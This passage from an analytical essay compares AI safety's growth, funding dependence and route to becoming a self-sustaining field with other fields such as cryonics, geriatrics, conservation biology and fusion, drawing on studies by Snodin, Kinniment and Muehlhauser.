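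So far AI safety has avoided most of what happened to cryonics. It too had popular books early on, and its early researchers worried about seeming weird. But scientists in neighbouring fields did not shut it out, and the largest AI companies hired safety researchers. One reason may be that progress in AI gave safety researchers something to test. They can check whether an idea for making a language model more honest works on today's models, whereas nobody can yet try to revive a frozen patient.

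### How long fields take to become self-sustaining

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment examined ten academic fields that were each trying to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and AI. They wanted to know when each field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and expertise without relying on a small group of people or funders. For every year of each field's history, they recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as the existence of an early prototype or a prestigious advocate.

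Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. Research on genetic circuits, which program the behaviour of cells, was the fastest, and research on growing meat from cells was the slowest.

The two fields that had not succeeded were atomically precise manufacturing (a later name for molecular nanotechnology) and a programme to reverse the damage of ageing. One had been going for 31 years and the other for 40. Leaving them out makes new fields seem to succeed faster than they do. The eight successes took 23.5 years on average, but the average rose to 31 years when Snodin included the other two using a standard statistical method for unfinished cases.

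Even 31 years is optimistic. Only cultured meat had a known result beyond 40 years, so the method in effect assumes that both unfinished fields will also succeed at 63 years. (Adding two values of 63 to the list gives an average of 31.4.) If either field never succeeds, the group has no average time to success.

Money alone did not make a field self-sustaining. Before becoming established, all eight successful fields had funders who were willing to risk failure and provided at least $1 million a year in 1990 prices. In some cases this funding came more than ten years before the field was established. The two unsuccessful fields also had that much for a decade or more. AI safety spending reached about the same level in 2015, but ten years of such funding does not guarantee that the field will become self-sustaining.

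The two unsuccessful fields had no early prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, while the other eight all had a prototype and faced no such opposition when they became established. This agrees with Muehlhauser's explanation but is hardly independent support, because both studies include molecular nanotechnology.

In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment explain how they chose the year for each field. Outside events often determined the year. A false report of controlled fusion in 1951 convinced several governments that they were behind in a race. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer break common codes, and within two years the US government was inviting research proposals. The release of ChatGPT was a comparable shock for AI safety.

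The dates are partly a matter of judgement. The same person recorded a field's conditions and chose the year it became self-sustaining, usually after 10 to 20 hours of research. That person may have favoured years when several conditions changed at once. Snodin found signs of this in the data and avoided results that depended on the exact year.

### Is AI safety self-sustaining yet?

Snodin defines a self-sustaining field as one with steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups that keep seeking that funding, and a shared identity. AI safety clearly has the research groups. Its identity is less settled, since people still disagree about whether the field includes work on bias or robustness.

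Funding is the hardest of the three to judge, because the field's philanthropic funding depends on Coefficient Giving but companies, universities and governments also pay for researchers. Technical research would probably survive the loss of its largest donor, though it would be smaller and more dependent on companies. Governance research outside government would be in more danger.

Whether AI safety looks slow or quick compared with other fields depends on the founding date chosen. If it began in 2000 and is only now becoming self-sustaining, it has taken about 26 years, longer than five of the eight successful technology fields. If it began in 2016, only genetic circuits took less time.

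Dependence on one donor is not unusual for a field of this kind. According to Muehlhauser, the John A. Hartford Foundation decided in the early 1980s to concentrate on geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million and was perhaps the field's second most important supporter in the United States, after the government's veterans' health service. By comparison, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

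Geriatrics already had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies when Hartford made it a priority, whereas AI safety received its funding at an earlier stage. Hartford then paid for training and research posts and helped get questions about old people into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject. AI safety has received much more money per year but has few permanent institutions of this kind. The main exceptions are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

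In environmentalism, foundations paid the early costs of many organisations, but the largest groups came to rely on individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. AI safety has never had a mass membership, and its research organisations may not be able to raise money this way, but campaign groups could try. These groups are the fastest-growing part of AI governance, though they started from a small base.

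### Is AI safety growing unusually fast?

The next table gives the most comparable growth rates. AI safety's age depends on whether the field began in 2000 or 2016.

| Measure | Period | Years since founding | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation biology articles | 1990 to 2012 | About 5 to 27 | 16% |
| Sustainability science authors | 1974 to 2010 | 0 to 36, from the first publications | 9% |
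| AI safety articles, ETO's broad count | 2017 to 2022 | 17 to 22, or 1 to 6 | 33% |
| Technical AI safety researchers, McAleese's lists | 2022 to 2025 | 22 to 25, or 6 to 9 | 26% to 30% |

AI safety grew much faster. Its small starting base doesn't fully explain the difference, at least for articles. ETO's figures imply over 3,000 safety articles in 2018, close to the number that conservation biology reached in 2012 after 22 years of growth. The number of safety articles then quadrupled in five years.

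But the total number of AI articles also grew, by 17% a year from 2017 to 2022, so a subfield growing at conservation biology's 16% would have become a slightly smaller share of AI research. AI safety's share grew by about 13% a year.

There is no matching figure for conservation biology, because its growth relative to ecology depends on how fast ecology was growing. If ecology articles increased by 5% a year, conservation biology gained on them by about 11% a year, nearly as fast as safety gained on AI. If ecology articles increased by just over 2% a year, conservation biology gained on ecology as fast as safety gained on AI. So on ETO's broad definition, most of AI safety's apparent advantage over conservation biology may come from the growth of AI.

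Other new topics within AI are a stricter comparison for safety because they grew during the same AI boom. ETO found that articles on large language models grew by 58% a year between 2019 and 2024, well above the 33% it reported for safety in earlier releases. Safety grew faster than the average AI topic but was not among the fastest.

The narrower counts are stronger evidence of unusually fast growth. Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2026. At 16% a year, a tenfold rise would take 15 years. The conferences less than doubled in size over those three years, so their growth explains only a small part of the increase. However, nobody seems to have counted conservation articles in the leading ecology journals during a similar surge. A three-year surge in a few prestigious venues may look exceptional only because nobody has searched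 for one in other fields.

Dividing by the host discipline can also overcorrect. New medical technology created the questions that bioethicists studied, and more capable AI likewise creates work for safety researchers. Some of the resulting growth is relabelling, but the rest responds to the problem the field exists to solve, so subtracting it as if it were inflation would be a mistake.

The choice of cases limits all these comparisons. Muehlhauser picked fields that resembled AI risk as it looked in 2016 and that had good histories available. Snodin and Kinniment preferred large fields, partly because data on them were easier to find. They came across the two failed fields in their sample through effective altruist and futurist circles, and they warn that fields found this way may be unusually ambitious and unusually likely to annoy mainstream scientists.

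Neither study includes a field that faded. The success rate would be 40% instead of 80% if, for every ten fields like those in Snodin's sample, another ten had lost their funding within a decade and left no trace. A better sample would start from old lists of new fields, such as the programmes a research funder launched in 1980, and follow each one to the present.
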